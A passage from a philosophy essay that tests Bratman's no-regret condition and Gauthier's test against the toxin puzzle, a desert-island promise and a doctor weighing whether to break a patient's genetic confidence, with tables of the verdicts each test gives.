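The pianist passes Bratman's test because he will be glad after the concert if he refuses the wine, and will wish he hadn't drunk it if he does. The woman with the toxin fails because she will spend the night in pain if she drinks it, wishing she had poured it away, and will have nothing to regret if she pours it away. She will be glad that she *intended* to drink, since it made her rich, but that is now in the past. On Bratman's view, she has to choose among the acts still open to her, while caring, as someone who makes plans, about how she will see her choice later.

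This separates the two cases better than the principle, which treats them alike because adopting the plan was rational in both. Bratman can approve of the doctor who stays resolute at four o'clock, since she will be glad by evening that she said nothing. He can do so without requiring anyone to swallow poison for money already in the bank.

The condition is less helpful when someone is mistaken about an exception. Suppose the doctor wrongly believes that telling some other secret would do a great deal of good, and never learns otherwise. She will regret her silence for years even though silence was best, so the condition doesn't support keeping her rule. A lack of regret can also mislead. A doctor who is proud of never having broken a confidence might look back with satisfaction on keeping Steve's secret, even after Kate became ill. The condition is a reliable guide only if the person's later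 feelings follow a sound judgement of what happened.

In a true exception, the doctor soundly judges that breaking the rule is better. She values the rule only for its results, so she will regret it if she keeps Steve's secret but not if she telephones. Kate's case therefore fails Bratman's no-regret condition, as the toxin case does.

### Which true exceptions the principle reaches

Gauthier's test is the version of the principle that could still require the doctor to stay silent. Suppose getting Steve into treatment is worth 150 points, and warning Kate is worth 200 after subtracting any damage to trust and to the doctor's disposition. Suppose also that Steve would have spoken only to a doctor who intended to keep every secret, and that he could tell which doctors did.

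| The doctor | Steve's treatment | Kate's warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to keep every secret, and keeps this one | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Intends to keep every secret, then telephones Kate | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| Never intended to keep every secret, so Steve stays away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the best, but Kate couldn't have planned on it, because Steve would have seen through her. Keeping the secret gives 150 points, and never having made the rule would have given none. By Gauthier's test she should therefore stay silent, for the same reason that the woman should drink the toxin. Her case is still a true exception, because telephoning would do 200 points more good than staying silent, counting only what happens from now on.

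The result depends heavily on whether Steve would also have confided in a doctor who made an exception for treatable inherited diseases. If so, his doctor could have helped both him and Kate without a strict rule. The alternative to her rule is then worth 350 points, more than the 150 she gets by keeping it, and by Gauthier's test she should telephone. Duncan and Newson observe that people already use genetics services where staff may share their information, which suggests that many patients would confide in a flexible doctor. The test gives the same result if the patient couldn't tell a strict doctor from a flexible one, because his doctor's actual intentions then made no difference to what he told her.

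The test does not support keeping the desert-island promise either. The promise can bring no further benefit, and if the survivor had never made it, he would have given the money to the hospital. Paying the jockey club is much worse, unless the few hours' comfort that the promise gave the dying man is worth more than everything the hospital could do with the money.

Gauthier's and Bratman's tests give these verdicts on keeping to the plan:

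| Plan | Gauthier's test | Bratman's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing wine before a concert | Passes | Passes |
| Drinking the toxin after the money has arrived | Passes | Fails |
| Keeping Steve's secret, if only a strict doctor would have learned it | Passes | Fails |
| Keeping Steve's secret, if he would have told a more flexible doctor | Fails | Fails |
| Keeping the desert-island promise | Fails | Fails |

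The principle therefore applies to a true exception only where the benefit came from being disposed to comply. Even there, the doctor has little reason to accept the principle. She has always kept her rule for the good it does, and Steve's 150 points are safe whatever she does next. If she gave up 200 points because of that earlier benefit, she would be counting something besides results.

She may see that she would do more good with patients like Steve if she accepted Gauthier's test. But that doesn't show that the test is correct, and she can't come to believe it just because believing it would do good, any more than the woman can intend to drink just because intending to would benefit her. If Steve can see this, he will keep his diagnosis to himself, and nobody will warn Kate.
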